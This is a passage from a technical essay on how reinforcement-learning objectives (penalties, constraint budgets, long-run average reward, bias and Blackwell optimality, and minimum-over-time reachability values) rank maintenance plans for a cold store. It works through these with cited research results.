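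A designer can avoid this by limiting the total violation instead of forbidding all violation. *Saute RL* (2022) gives the agent a violation budget and adds the remaining budget to the state. This is a form of *state augmentation*, which means adding a record of the past to the state the agent acts on. The agent gets its normal reward until the budget runs out and a penalty after that. With an undiscounted budget of 20 degree-days, "Overhaul now" uses 15 and then no more. "Run to ruin" exceeds the budget on day 102 and "Run worn" on day 209. A high enough penalty for exceeding the budget would therefore leave the overhaul as the only acceptable plan of the three.

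According to *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), this approach restricts the agent to policies that never exceed the cost limit. A later variant by Jiang and colleagues scales the penalty with the size of the excess, which is meant to allow softer limits, such as a limit on expected cost.

### When the owner accepts a small risk

Many owners would accept some chance of failure, but a fixed penalty then does not work even in very simple cases. The usual model is a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which the agent maximises expected reward while keeping an expected total cost under a limit. Massiani and colleagues give an example with two actions. The safe action earns nothing, and the risky one earns a reward but causes failure. The agent picks the risky action with probability θ. With γ = 0.1, the discounted reward and the discounted risk are both 0.1θ, so a risk limit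 of 0.01 makes θ = 0.1 the best choice.

With a penalty of p in place of the limit, the agent maximises

0.1θ(1 − 0.1p).

This is a straight line in θ. If p is below 10, the agent always takes the risky action, and if p is above 10, it never does. At exactly 10 the line is flat, so every value of θ is optimal, including 0.1 and the value that makes failure certain. No penalty makes all the optimal policies acceptable. This is because a limit on risk often requires the agent to randomise between actions in fixed proportions, but a penalised agent randomises only between actions it values equally, so it has no reason to prefer one proportion to another. A risk limit of zero avoids this problem because the agent can stay in the kernel.

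Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements throughout deep learning. Their example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below a limit between 0 and 1. Adding c · sin x to the objective never gives the right answer. For c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. For c above 1, it is at 0, where cos x is larger than the limit requires. This is worse than the two-action example, where the right answer was at least tied for best.

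They also object that a penalty coefficient has no meaning of its own. A designer had to train a neural network seven times to find a coefficient that removed half its connections. Lowering the coefficient later relaxes the requirement, though it may look like routine tuning. A cold-store owner can check whether the manager complied with a limit of "at most a 1% chance of ruin", but not with a penalty of 265 for ruin.

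They accept fixed weights for soft preferences, and their objection does not cover classical methods that penalize only the amount by which a solution exceeds its limit. For hard limits, one alternative they discuss is the Lagrangian method, which raises the penalty coefficient during training while the solution exceeds the limit and lowers it when the solution is below the limit.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained control policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone under an explicit risk limit. Their method can limit the probability of failure during a whole run, which is not equivalent to limiting the expected total cost. They proved that, with high probability, the policy exceeds its limit during training by at most a margin that shrinks as their estimates improve, but they acknowledge that their experiments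 did not meet all the assumptions of the proof.

### When no policy is safe

When a system is subject to random disturbances, there may be no kernel to stay in. According to *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025), if the disturbances can be arbitrarily large, the system leaves its safe set in finite time with probability 1, whatever the controller does. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) notes that even with milder randomness, every policy has some chance of eventually failing unless the system starts where it can stay safe with probability 1.

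The agent then weighs the penalty against the cost of making a violation less likely. Suppose a compressor breaks down with a chance of 1 in 1,000 a day under ordinary care and 1 in 10,000 under the best care available. It will break down eventually in both cases. If a breakdown carries a penalty p and γ = 0.99, the expected discounted penalty is 0.090p with ordinary care and 0.010p with the best, so the agent chooses the best care only if its total extra discounted cost is below 0.08p. Raising p can justify more expensive care, but cannot rule out the breakdown.

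Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, worked out what large penalties do when no policy can rule out failure and the agent does not discount. Their agents try to reach a goal but may enter a state from which they can't reach it. An infinite penalty is useless, because every policy then has an infinite expected cost. A large enough finite penalty makes the agent first minimise its chance of failure, then choose the lowest-cost policy among those that remain. Their example is climbing Everest, where every route carries a risk of death.

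With discounting, even a very large penalty can fail to make the agent choose the policy with the lower probability of ruin. For example, one policy might lead to certain ruin on day 200, while another has a 20% chance of ruin on day 10 and none afterwards. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of size p gives expected discounted penalties of 0.134p and 0.181p, so the agent prefers certain ruin however large p is. This can't happen in the deterministic theorem, because the agent there always has a policy with no risk.

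Massiani and colleagues expect their result to carry over to random disturbances if the system starts in a set from which it can stay safe despite them. If no such set exists, they expect penalties to do harm and recommend a limit on risk. *The Weakest Link* (2026), a later paper on training language models, partly supports this. It lets the penalty grow without limit. If the best policy's value stays finite, that policy satisfies the constraint with probability 1. If no policy can satisfy the constraint, every policy's value goes to minus infinity, which is the problem Kolobov and colleagues identified.

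Thomas and colleagues sketch a bound for random systems that tolerates actions with a failure probability below some level π. Every other action must lead to failure within H steps with probability at least q. The bound requires qγᴴ to be greater than π, so at γ = 0.99 and H = 100, tolerating a 1% risk means that every forbidden action must carry a risk of at least 2.7%. The bound therefore works only if there is a clear gap between tolerable and intolerable actions, which gradual wear is unlikely to leave. Thomas and colleagues also remark that q can't exceed π, but if that were true, the condition could never hold.

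*Viability of Future Actions* keeps the system deterministic but makes the policy random by rewarding the agent for spreading its choices over many actions. Such an agent gives every action some probability, including fatal ones, so no finite penalty makes it perfectly safe. A large enough penalty can still make fatal actions as rare as the designer likes. Above a finite threshold, the most likely action in each state is safe, so always taking that action gives a safe policy.

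The reward for variety also makes the agent avoid places where few of its actions are safe. In a grid world with a cliff, agents with a stronger reward for variety walked further from the edge. A manager who overhauls on the last possible day has no such margin. But the reward for variety lowers performance, and the penalty has to rise with it or the agent becomes less safe. In one simulation, some hopping robots learned to stand still.

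### Learning under a heavy penalty

Massiani and colleagues' theorem is about optimal policies, which an agent still has to find. When Thomas and colleagues increased C, their agents committed fewer violations but learned to earn rewards more slowly. One reason, according to *CSPO* (2026), is that large coefficients make the gradient estimates noisier and can lead to overly cautious behaviour. Massiani and colleagues therefore suggest using the smallest sufficient penalty, even though a larger one would leave the optimal policy unchanged. They also warn that their guarantee doesn't cover policies stored in neural networks, where values inside and outside the kernel affect one another.

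Even a small penalty can stop an agent from learning. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes a navigation task with a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path. An agent can avoid every such step, so the best policy is the same with or without the penalty. Yet the success rate fell to zero for every type of network tested, because the agents stayed on known safe ground until time ran out. A bonus for exploring new states brought two of the networks back to success rates of 55–60%. The same penalty caused no collapse in another task with no safe place to wait.

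A maintenance agent can rarely stay safe by waiting, because the machine wears out in the meantime. But an agent penalized for every warm day may never finish an overhaul, and so never learn that the violations stop afterwards.

Penalties have nonetheless worked well in some tests. Massiani and colleagues cite a 2019 OpenAI benchmark in which penalties outperformed a specialised method for constrained problems. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* uses no penalty. The agent learns a separate safety value for each action, based on how close the system will come to failure. This value caps the action's worth however large the rewards are, so the designer has no penalty to tune. In simulated control tasks with adversarial disturbances, the trained agents committed almost no violations.

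## The long-run average: why any finite spell of violation costs nothing

A discounting designer has to choose γ, and one who relies on penalties has to choose their size. The long-run average needs neither number. Its formula is

g = lim (1/n) · E[r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁] as n → ∞,

where E stands for the expected value. Another name for g is the *gain*. All steps have the same weight, so a violation doesn't become cheaper by happening later. But that weight is 1/n, which shrinks to nothing as n grows.

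Suppose the rewards of two runs differ only in the first k steps, by at most D per step. Their totals over n steps then differ by at most kD, and their means by at most kD/n. However large k and D are, this bound goes to zero as n grows, so the two runs have the same long-run average.

The table shows the mean reward per day in the cold store after various periods. It includes a fourth plan, an overhaul that keeps the store three degrees out of range for ten years and then in range forever.

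| Plan | 100 days | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run worn | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.1 |
| Overhaul now | −0.15 | −0.04 | −0.004 | −0.0004 | 0 |
| Ten-year overhaul | −3 | −3 | −3 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Run to ruin | 0 | −7.26 | −9.73 | −9.97 | −10 |

"Overhaul now" has the best long-run average of the original plans, and the ten-year overhaul ties with it. The long overhaul loses 10,950 degree-days, as many as "Run worn" would lose in 300 years, but a finite loss doesn't change the long-run average. An agent that maximises this average will therefore accept any finite spell of violation that permanently lowers the rate of violation afterwards, even slightly.

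An agent that maximises the long-run average gains nothing by delaying a permanent violation. "Run to ruin" has an average of −10 whether the unit fails on day 100 or after a million days. Discounting at γ = 0.99 favoured certain ruin on day 200 over a 20% chance of ruin on day 10, whatever the penalty. The expected averages of these two options are −10 and −2, so an agent that maximises the average takes the 20% risk.

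The average's counterpart in temporal logic is the "absolute liveness" requirement, which no finite stretch of behaviour can violate. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) study these requirements in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*. "Always, eventually in range" is one of them. "Always in range" is not, but "eventually always in range" is, since it only requires the store to stay in range forever from some day on. Of the four plans, only the two overhauls satisfy this version. Kazemi and colleagues translate such requirements into rewards, so that an agent maximising the average also maximises its chance of meeting the requirement. Among the policies that do this, it can then maximise a second average, such as energy saved.

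### Violations that never stop

Even infinitely many violations can leave the long-run average unchanged if they become rare enough. Suppose the store is out of range on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It has had only 20 violations by day 1,000,000, and its long-run average is 0.

The violations don't have to be this sparse. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, prove this using a system with one state and two actions, which earn 1 and 0. Always choosing the good action gives an average of 1. So does choosing the bad action in longer and longer blocks, if the good stretches between them grow faster. For example, suppose a policy has had 2ⁿ/n bad days by day 2ⁿ. By day 1,048,576, it has had 52,428 bad days, and the last 24,834 of them were consecutive, a spell of 68 years. The share of bad days is then 5% and falls towards zero, while their number grows without limit.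 Wang and Si show that the accumulated loss of an average-optimal policy can grow faster than any given rate that is slower than linear in the length of the run.

Some runs have no long-run average. Let the store be in range for one day, out of range for two, in range for four, out for eight, and so on, doubling each time. At the end of each bad block, exactly 1/3 of the days so far have been good. At the end of each good block after the first, the share is 5/7, then 21/31, then 85/127, approaching 2/3. The mean therefore keeps moving between 1/3 and about 2/3 and never settles. To cover such cases, Wang and Si define a lower average, the lowest level to which the mean keeps returning, and an upper average, the highest. Here they are 1/3 and 2/3. The lower average is the natural choice for upkeep, because the upper one lets a manager choose audit dates when the share of good days is highest.

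All of these schedules depend on the date. If the system has finitely many states and the policy looks only at the present state, the average always exists, as Dewanto and Gallagher note. Each state then either recurs in a fixed share of steps or stops occurring, so violations that recur forever lower the average. Some policy of this kind also achieves the best possible average, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring the date. Learning agents are different because they change their behaviour as they learn.

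### When every plan ends in ruin

The long-run average is useless for comparing policies when the agent can't avoid an absorbing failure. Suppose the compressor has a 1% chance of failing each day under careless maintenance and a 0.01% chance under careful maintenance. Once it fails, nobody can replace it, and the store stays ten degrees out of range. The compressor's expected life is 100 days with careless maintenance and 10,000 days, or about 27 years, with careful maintenance. It eventually fails either way, so both long-run averages are −10, and the agent has no reason to prefer careful maintenance.

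The same thing happens in tasks that end. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that researchers often model the end of a task as a state with zero reward that the system never leaves. Every policy that reaches this state then has a long-run average reward of 0.

If someone could replace the compressor, the average would work well. Suppose a replacement takes five days, during which the temperature is ten degrees out of range. Each cycle then includes 50 degree-days of violation, and the average is −50/105 ≈ −0.48 with careless maintenance and −50/10,005 ≈ −0.005 with careful maintenance.

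When the failure is permanent, an obvious alternative is to maximise the *expected time to failure*. Let h(s) be the expected number of steps before the system fails from state s. It is zero in a failed state, and otherwise

h(s) = 1 + E[h(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. With a constant failure chance p, this becomes h = 1 + (1 − p)h, so h = 1/p, which gives the 100 and 10,000 days above. In *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, Zhang and Ross (2021) use the same kind of quantity, the mean first passage time from one state to another, to measure how quickly a system forgets where it started.

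Expected time to failure can't rank plans that each have some chance of never failing, because it is infinite for all of them. A plan with a 50% chance of ruin therefore ties with one that has a 1% chance. The average separates these two, at −5 and −0.1 respectively if the store is otherwise in range. Each measure can therefore rank some plans that the other can't. Expected time to failure also doesn't count any lapses before the unit fails.

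### Bias: counting what the average leaves out

One way to restore the missing information is to keep the average as the main criterion and use a second one to break ties. The *bias* of a policy is the total by which its rewards exceed or fall short of its own average:

h = E[(r₀ − g) + (r₁ − g) + (r₂ − g) + …].

For "Overhaul now", g is 0, so the bias is the full penalty for the repair, −15. Under "Run worn", the running total rises by 0.1 on each good day, reaches 0.9, and drops back to 0 on the day of the lapse. Because the total never settles, the bias is by convention its mean over the cycle, 0.45.

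| Plan | Average | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Run worn | −0.1 | 0.45 |
| Overhaul now | 0 | −15 |
| Ten-year overhaul | 0 | −10,950 |
| Run to ruin | −10 | 1,000 |

A *bias-optimal* policy has the highest bias among the policies with the best average. This criterion breaks the tie between the two overhauls in favour of the short one. The restriction to the best average rules out "Run to ruin", which has by far the highest bias because its first 100 days are ten degrees better than its own poor average. Reinhardt and colleagues say that a bias-optimal policy also has the best average, but their formula omits this restriction and, taken literally, would select "Run to ruin".

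Bias can also rank plans that are all certain to end in permanent failure. Each day before the failure scores 10 above the long-run average of −10, so the bias is 1,000 under careless maintenance and 100,000 under careful maintenance. When every plan ends in the same permanent failure and has no lapses before it, maximising bias is the same as maximising expected time to failure. Earlier lapses reduce the bias by their size in degree-days, so a repair that causes a 15-degree-day lapse is worthwhile if it extends the unit's expected life by more than a day and a half.

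However, bias only decides between policies with the same average. The ten-year overhaul still beats "Run worn" because its average is better by a tenth of a degree per day.

### Blackwell optimality

The average and the bias are the first two terms of a formula for the discounted sum. Dewanto and Gallagher give it as

v = g/(1 − γ) + h + e,

where v is the discounted sum and the error e goes to zero as γ approaches 1. For "Run worn" at γ = 0.99, the first two terms give −10 + 0.45 = −9.55, which matches the discounted sum to two decimal places. As γ approaches 1, the first term grows without limit, so a sufficiently patient agent puts the average first and the bias second.

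Two plans can tie on both average and bias. For example, starting the overhaul on day 0 or, if the unit can still be saved then, on day 48 gives the same average, 0, and the same bias, −15. In 1969, the mathematician Arthur Veinott introduced a sequence of criteria, starting with the average and then the bias, in which each criterion breaks ties left by the earlier ones. For a system with finitely many states, the sequence ends at *Blackwell optimality*. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor from some critical value up to 1.

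Among the three original plans, "Overhaul now" is Blackwell optimal. The critical value of γ is about 0.9934, where it overtook "Run worn" in the discounted comparison. If the manager can also wait until day 48, the later overhaul is Blackwell optimal instead, because its discounted cost is lower at every γ below 1. Blackwell optimality therefore restores, as a tie-break, the preference for postponement that the average removed, along with the risk of misjudging the last day for repairs.

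*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (Pitera and Stettner, 2026) outlines why a Blackwell-optimal policy exists in finite problems. These problems have finitely many deterministic policies that depend only on the state. Each policy's discounted sum is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so any two sums are either identical or cross at finitely many points. The ranking of policies therefore can't change once γ is above the last crossing.

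With infinitely many policies, there may be no last crossing. Suppose the manager can choose an overhaul of any length, and an overhaul of k days puts the temperature one degree out of range while it lasts and leaves a permanent loss of 1/k degrees a day afterwards. A discounting manager's best k is roughly the square root of the effective horizon, so about 10 days for a horizon of 100 days and 100 days for a horizon of 10,000. No k is best for every γ close to 1. No k has the best long-run average either, because a longer overhaul always has a better average. Pitera and Stettner mention that counterexamples also exist when the system has infinitely many states.

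The result is weaker for agents that care about the spread of outcomes as well as their mean. Pitera and Stettner study an objective of this kind, under which the best discounted policy usually changes over time. They report that if the agent takes the rule this policy uses at any fixed step and applies it forever, the rule is optimal for the long-run objective, provided γ is close enough to 1, with the threshold depending on the step.

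### Limiting the losses of an agent that is still learning

Bias describes a known system, but a manager may not know how fast the unit wears. Wang and Si consider *robust* problems, in which the agent has a set of possible models and wants the highest average it can guarantee whichever model is true. They prove that any learning policy whose average shortfall goes to zero in every model achieves this guarantee.

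The long-run average does not measure the losses along the way. Wang and Si therefore define the *transient value*, the total by which a policy's expected rewards exceed or fall short of the guaranteed average, again in the worst model. This total is at most the gap between the highest and lowest bias of any state, but it has no lower limit, as their one-state example shows. The shortfall of a typical learning algorithm grows with the square root of the time elapsed, because the algorithm never stops exploring, so a run 100 times as long loses about ten times as much.

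Wang and Si construct a policy that avoids this. The agent starts by assuming the worst model and follows the best policy for it, while a statistical test checks whether the observed transitions fit. If they don't, the agent switches to a learning algorithm for the rest of that stage. Later stages are longer and use a test with a lower false-alarm probability, ρ. Lowering ρ slows detection only a little, because the upper bound on the expected delay grows with the logarithm of 1/ρ. Cutting ρ from 1% to 0.01% less than doubles that bound. The total shortfall never exceeds about the size of the gap in bias.

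For the cold store, the manager would maintain the unit as if it wore out at the fastest plausible rate, and try less maintenance only after using the records to rule that rate out. This seems like sensible engineering practice, and it comes with a guarantee in this setting.

The guarantee requires that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Wang and Si show why with a system in which the agent makes a single choice. One action leads to a reward of 1 forever, the other to 0 forever, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Whatever it does, it loses at least half a unit per step, on average, forever in at least one possible model. A manager is in the same position when choosing between two untested repair methods, one of which would destroy the only compressor.

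### The dispute over discounting in endless tasks

Some researchers think discounting is ill-defined for endless tasks, not just inconvenient. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, begin with the usual definition of a discounted-optimal policy as one at least as good as every other policy from every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can store a separate action for each state. In large problems it can't, and has to use *function approximation*, a compact formula such as a neural network that covers many states at once. The agent then usually can't represent the optimal policy. Of the policies it can represent, one may be better when the cooling unit is new and another when it is worn, and the definition doesn't determine which is better overall.

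The obvious solution is to give each state a weight and maximise the weighted sum of discounted values. Naik and colleagues consider two sets of weights. Weighting by where the agent starts gives too much importance, in their view, to states it may never see again. Weighting by how often the agent visits each state makes the discount factor irrelevant, because the weighted sum is always g/(1 − γ), which ranks policies in the same order as the average g for any γ. For example, at γ = 0.99 the discounted cost of "Run worn" is 9.55 at the start of a ten-day cycle and 10.46 on the day of a lapse. Its mean over the cycle is 10, which is the average cost of 0.1 a day multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

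Not every discounting algorithm maximises the average. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a repeated choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after five steps. If both routes take five steps and the larger reward comes on the last, the averages are 0.2 and 0.4. Common algorithms pick the action with the higher discounted value in each state, so they take the smaller reward whenever 2γ⁴ is less than 1, that is, when γ is below about 0.84. Raising γ above this threshold would fix the problem, but the threshold depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the agent doesn't know in advance.

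The argument succeeds against the state-by-state definition but is less convincing against discounting from a fixed start. The cold store has a first day, and discounting from that day gives every plan a single number, so the problem is well defined. Whether that number gives too much weight to the early days depends on what the owner values.

Reinhardt and colleagues disagree, calling the average sensible but "not highly suitable in practice". They object that it leaves many policies tied for best and ignores short-term costs, although present gains are usually worth more than future ones. They argue that bias fixes only the first problem, while discounting fixes both.

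They compare the three criteria on a simple energy store. At each step, the operator can buy or sell up to a quarter of the store's capacity, paying 2 per unit bought and receiving 1 per unit sold, while random imbalances change the level by up to 5% in either direction. Buying a quarter of the capacity and immediately selling it loses 0.25. Ignoring the imbalances, an operator who does this a thousand times before switching to the best policy loses 250 but still has the best possible long-run average. With their discount factor γ of 0.99, the discounted loss is about 12.7.

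The two sides disagree less about ordinary upkeep than their language suggests. Reinhardt and colleagues argue for discount factors very close to 1. At the daily value of about 0.99995 that follows from their 20-year plant, a manager who discounts chooses the five-day overhaul, as does one who uses the long-run average. The discounting manager would choose an overhaul of up to about 694 days over "Run worn", but would reject the ten-year one because its discounted cost is about 10,000, against 2,050 for "Run worn". The choice of criterion matters for projects that last years, where the average is hard to defend because few owners would accept ten years of spoiled stock for a slightly better store afterwards.

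### Experiments

Maximising the average is harder to compute. Its Bellman equation is

h(s) = r(s) − g + E[h(s′)],

and adding the same constant to every h leaves it true. Two sets of estimates that differ by a constant therefore stay equally far apart however often the agent updates them. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) notes that the update is not a contraction under any measure of distance, and that the theory is less developed than for discounting. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), recent work has produced efficient algorithms, but many basic statistical questions remain open.

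Agents that maximise the average can nonetheless learn well. In 2021, Zhang and Ross adapted TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, to maximise the average and compared it with the original on three simulated robots that had to run without falling. Each version trained for ten million steps, with ten random seeds. A robot that fell during training received a penalty of 100 and continued from a new starting position. In the tests, a run ended at the first fall, and the score was the total undiscounted reward up to that point.

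On the easiest robot, TRPO with its best discount factor did as well as the average-reward version. On the hardest, a humanoid, the average-reward version scored 50% higher in runs of up to 1,000 steps and 913% higher in runs of up to 10,000. All ten of its humanoids stayed upright for the full 10,000 steps. The humanoids trained with discounting ran faster at first, but half fell within about 450 steps and none got beyond 4,806. Their best discount factor was 0.95, an effective horizon of 20 steps. Staying upright is a maintained condition, so this is good evidence for using the average in maintenance tasks. However, the test score was undiscounted, which also favoured the agents trained without discounting.

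Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) later extended the approach in *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, adapting an algorithm that rewards varied behaviour. Their version outperformed three earlier average-reward methods on standard control tasks. They also tested the original discounted algorithm on a simulated swimmer, with 30 seeds per setting. It failed at the default γ of 0.99 and succeeded only after careful tuning. Kazemi and colleagues tested their translation of logical requirements in environments without resets, where the agent has to continue from whatever state it reaches. Their method reliably found optimal policies, including where earlier discounting methods failed.

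A compromise is to keep discounting but subtract an estimate of the average from every reward, which researchers call *reward centering*. If a humanoid earns about 8 per step and γ is 0.999, the average adds about 8,000 to the discounted sum in every state. Without centering, a neural network has to learn the small differences between states on top of that constant. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) tested centering on 21 tasks that never end. Without it, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 cut the humanoid's advantage over random behaviour by 42% to 75%, depending on the algorithm. Centering improved or maintained performance on every task, but some decline at high γ remained. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) reports a similar decline with a simpler way of estimating the average.

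Wan and colleagues also found that counting the rewards after a fall can make agents careless. They trained one group of humanoids to maximise rewards only up to the first fall, and another to maximise rewards before and after falls, with a penalty of 10 per fall. Both groups used discounting, and the researchers scored them by reward per step. With the best-performing algorithm, the first group earned 6.2 per step and fell 1.4 times in 10,000 steps, while the second earned 8.0 and fell 163.5 times. At that rate, the penalties reduced the second group's reward by only 0.16 per step, far less than it gained from running recklessly. In a separate comparison, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 reduced falls from 215 to 2, while the reward per step, excluding penalties, stayed at 7.6.

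## The minimum over time: scoring a run by its worst moment

Under a sum or an average, enough good steps can make up for any bad one, which is how a humanoid that falls 163 times can outscore one that hardly ever falls. A *minimum-over-time objective* removes that possibility by giving the whole run the score of its worst step:

min(r₀, r₁, r₂, …).

The objective comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory used to work out from which states a system can avoid failure. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) surveys its use with learning agents. Engineers in this field usually score a state by its *signed safety margin*, the distance to the nearest limit, positive inside the allowed range and negative outside it. If the cold store has to stay between 2 and 8 °C, its margin is 3 at 5 °C, 0 at 8 °C and −1 at 9 °C. The state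 reward in the earlier calculations is the same quantity, except that it is 0 everywhere inside the range.

If the lowest margin of a run is positive, the store never leaves its range, and the size of that margin shows how much room it has to spare. A run that stays in the viability kernel keeps its lowest margin at 0 or above. (Some authors reverse the signs, so that a positive number means a violation, and take the maximum.)

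### Depth counts, duration does not

The minimums for the cold store are −1 for "Run worn", −3 for "Overhaul now" and −10 for "Run to ruin". A manager who maximises the minimum lets the store lapse by one degree every tenth day forever, because an overhaul would mean five days with a lapse of three degrees.

Nothing that happens later can raise a minimum, so no amount of compliance buys back a deep violation. A repair is worthwhile only if it is shallower than the worst violation it prevents. If the repair puts the store v degrees out of range and the unrepaired unit would put it c degrees out, the condition is

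v < c.

The length of a repair doesn't affect whether the manager accepts it. The manager would accept ten years at 0.9 degrees out of range to prevent the one-degree lapses, but not one day at three degrees. Although the minimum gives the distant future full weight, the condition for accepting a repair that prevents a permanent violation is the same as for a discounting agent with γ close to 0. The minimum does favour repairs that prevent something worse, so the manager would choose the overhaul if the only alternative were ruin.

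The minimum ignores when the worst moment occurs, so the manager gains nothing by deferring problems, but also gets no credit for delaying a failure that is bound to come.

The minimum also doesn't depend on how often violations occur, so a store that is one degree out of range once in a century scores the same as one that is one degree out every day. The long-run average has the opposite fault, since no finite period of violation affects it, however severe. The minimum might suit an owner of vaccines that tolerate being one degree out of range but spoil at three, but it is the wrong objective for goods that deteriorate a little with every warm day.

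### The safety Bellman equation

In terms of the margin m(s), the recursion for the minimum is

V(s) = min(m(s), V(s′)).

When the agent has a choice, s′ is the next state with the highest value. In a deterministic system, the agent doesn't need to remember its past. An earlier breach may cap the run's score, but the policy with the highest minimum reward from now on is still at least as good as any other.

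Unlike a discounted sum, this value gives early warning of a failure without shrinking the penalty. Under "Run to ruin", V is −10 on day 100. On day 99 it is min(0, −10) = −10. Repeating this step back to day 0 gives −10 for all hundred days when the thermometer reads normal.

The classical way to solve the recursion is to divide the state space into a grid. According to Ganai and colleagues, engineers have used this on systems with at most six dimensions, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For larger systems, an agent has to learn the values from experience, which is difficult because the recursion is not a contraction. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues give a short proof in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018). Suppose every estimate for the cold store starts at −20. Each update computes min(m(s),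 −20), which is −20, so the estimates satisfy the equation and never improve. The same happens with any constant below the lowest margin. The calculation gives the right answer if it starts from the margins, but a learning agent can't rely on that, because once its estimates around a recurring cycle of states are all too low, they keep one another low.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, made the recursion learnable by adding a discount factor:

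V(s) = (1 − γ) · m(s) + γ · min(m(s), V(s′)).

This makes the update a contraction, so the estimates converge from any starting point. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true minimum. Fisac and colleagues checked the learned values against exact and numerical solutions, then applied the method to simulated systems with up to 18 dimensions.

### How discounting brings deferral back

Under this equation, the value of a compliant day with a reward of 0 is γ times the value of the next day. The values on day 0 are −γ⁹ for "Run worn", −3 for "Overhaul now" and −10γ¹⁰⁰ for "Run to ruin".

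| γ | Run worn | Overhaul now | Run to ruin | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.63 | −3 | −0.06 | Run to ruin |
| 0.98 | −0.83 | −3 | −1.33 | Run worn |
| 0.99 | −0.91 | −3 | −3.66 | Run worn |
| Limit as γ → 1 | −1 | −3 | −10 | Run worn |

Below γ ≈ 0.975, the manager chooses ruin. The undiscounted minimum doesn't reward delay, so this preference comes entirely from discounting, which is there to make learning possible. The manager also chooses ruin over a wider range of discount factors than under the discounted sum, where the threshold was about 0.953. Between these two values, the manager still avoids ruin under the discounted sum because the sum counts the fact that ruin lasts forever, while the discounted minimum depends only on how deep the ruin is and when it begins.

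The same happens at the last chance for repairs. At γ = 0.95, a manager who maximizes a discounted sum would overhaul the unit 52 days before the breakdown. With a discounted minimum, the overhaul scores −3 and the breakdown scores −0.69, so the manager lets the unit fail. Overhauling would be the better choice only if the breakdown were at most 23 days away.

Signed margins add another error. Suppose the store sits at 5 °C, three degrees inside its range, until the unit fails k days later and the margin drops to −10 for good. The discounted value is

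3 − 13γᵏ.

At γ = 0.95, this value is positive whenever ruin is at least 29 days away, and at γ = 0.99 whenever it is at least 146 days away. A positive value should mean that the store is safe, but here its ruin is already unavoidable. Designers reduce the problem by raising γ towards 1 during training, but this makes training less stable, because convergence is guaranteed only when γ is below 1.

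The obvious alternative is to discount each margin by its date and take the minimum of m₀, γm₁, γ²m₂ and so on, a rule that Tang and colleagues include in their list of aggregation rules. It gives the same three values for the cold store, but it goes wrong with positive margins. A store that stays three degrees inside its range forever would score 0, because the discounted margins shrink towards 0. Akametalu and colleagues avoid this by choosing a number L that no margin exceeds in size, subtracting it before discounting and adding it back afterwards:

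Z = L + min over t of γᵗ(mₜ − L).

This also makes the update a contraction. In a test where a mass had to stay within position and speed limits, starting from all zeros instead of the usual values changed the result by only 0.0003.

However, this equation distorts the ranking of maintenance plans more than the equation of Fisac and colleagues does. With the cold store's rewards and L = 10, a compliant first day contributes −10 inside the minimum, and ruin on day 100 contributes −20γ¹⁰⁰. At γ = 0.99 that is only −7.3, so ruin doesn't change the minimum and the plan scores 0. "Run worn" scores −0.05 and the overhaul −3. The manager would therefore choose ruin, while the equation of Fisac and colleagues favours "Run worn" at the same discount factor.

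Akametalu and colleagues designed the formula to classify states, not to rank plans, and they note that no single value of Z separates safe states from unsafe ones. A state is certainly unsafe if Z is at or below 0, but it is certainly safe only if Z exceeds L(1 − γᵀ), where T is an upper limit on how long the worst moment can take to arrive. With L = 10 and T = 100 days, that threshold is 6.3 at γ = 0.99, which a store with a margin of at most 3 can never reach. At γ = 0.999, the threshold falls to 0.95.

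In *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026) criticise both discounted versions because their values no longer identify the true safe set. They return to a discounted sum, with zero reward in every safe state and a negative reward during a violation. Since all the discount weights are positive, the sum is zero if the system stays safe and negative if it doesn't, whatever the discount factor. They prove this for deterministic systems in continuous time.

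The cold store's state reward already has this form, and the discounted sums for all three plans are negative. A plan without violations would score 0 and rank first at any γ. But all three have violations, so their signs can't rank them, and ranking them by the size of the sum again favours ruin at γ = 0.95. The sign may also be hard to detect in practice. At that γ, ruin 1,000 days away gives a sum of about −10⁻²⁰, which no neural network could distinguish from zero.

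### Separating stability from accuracy

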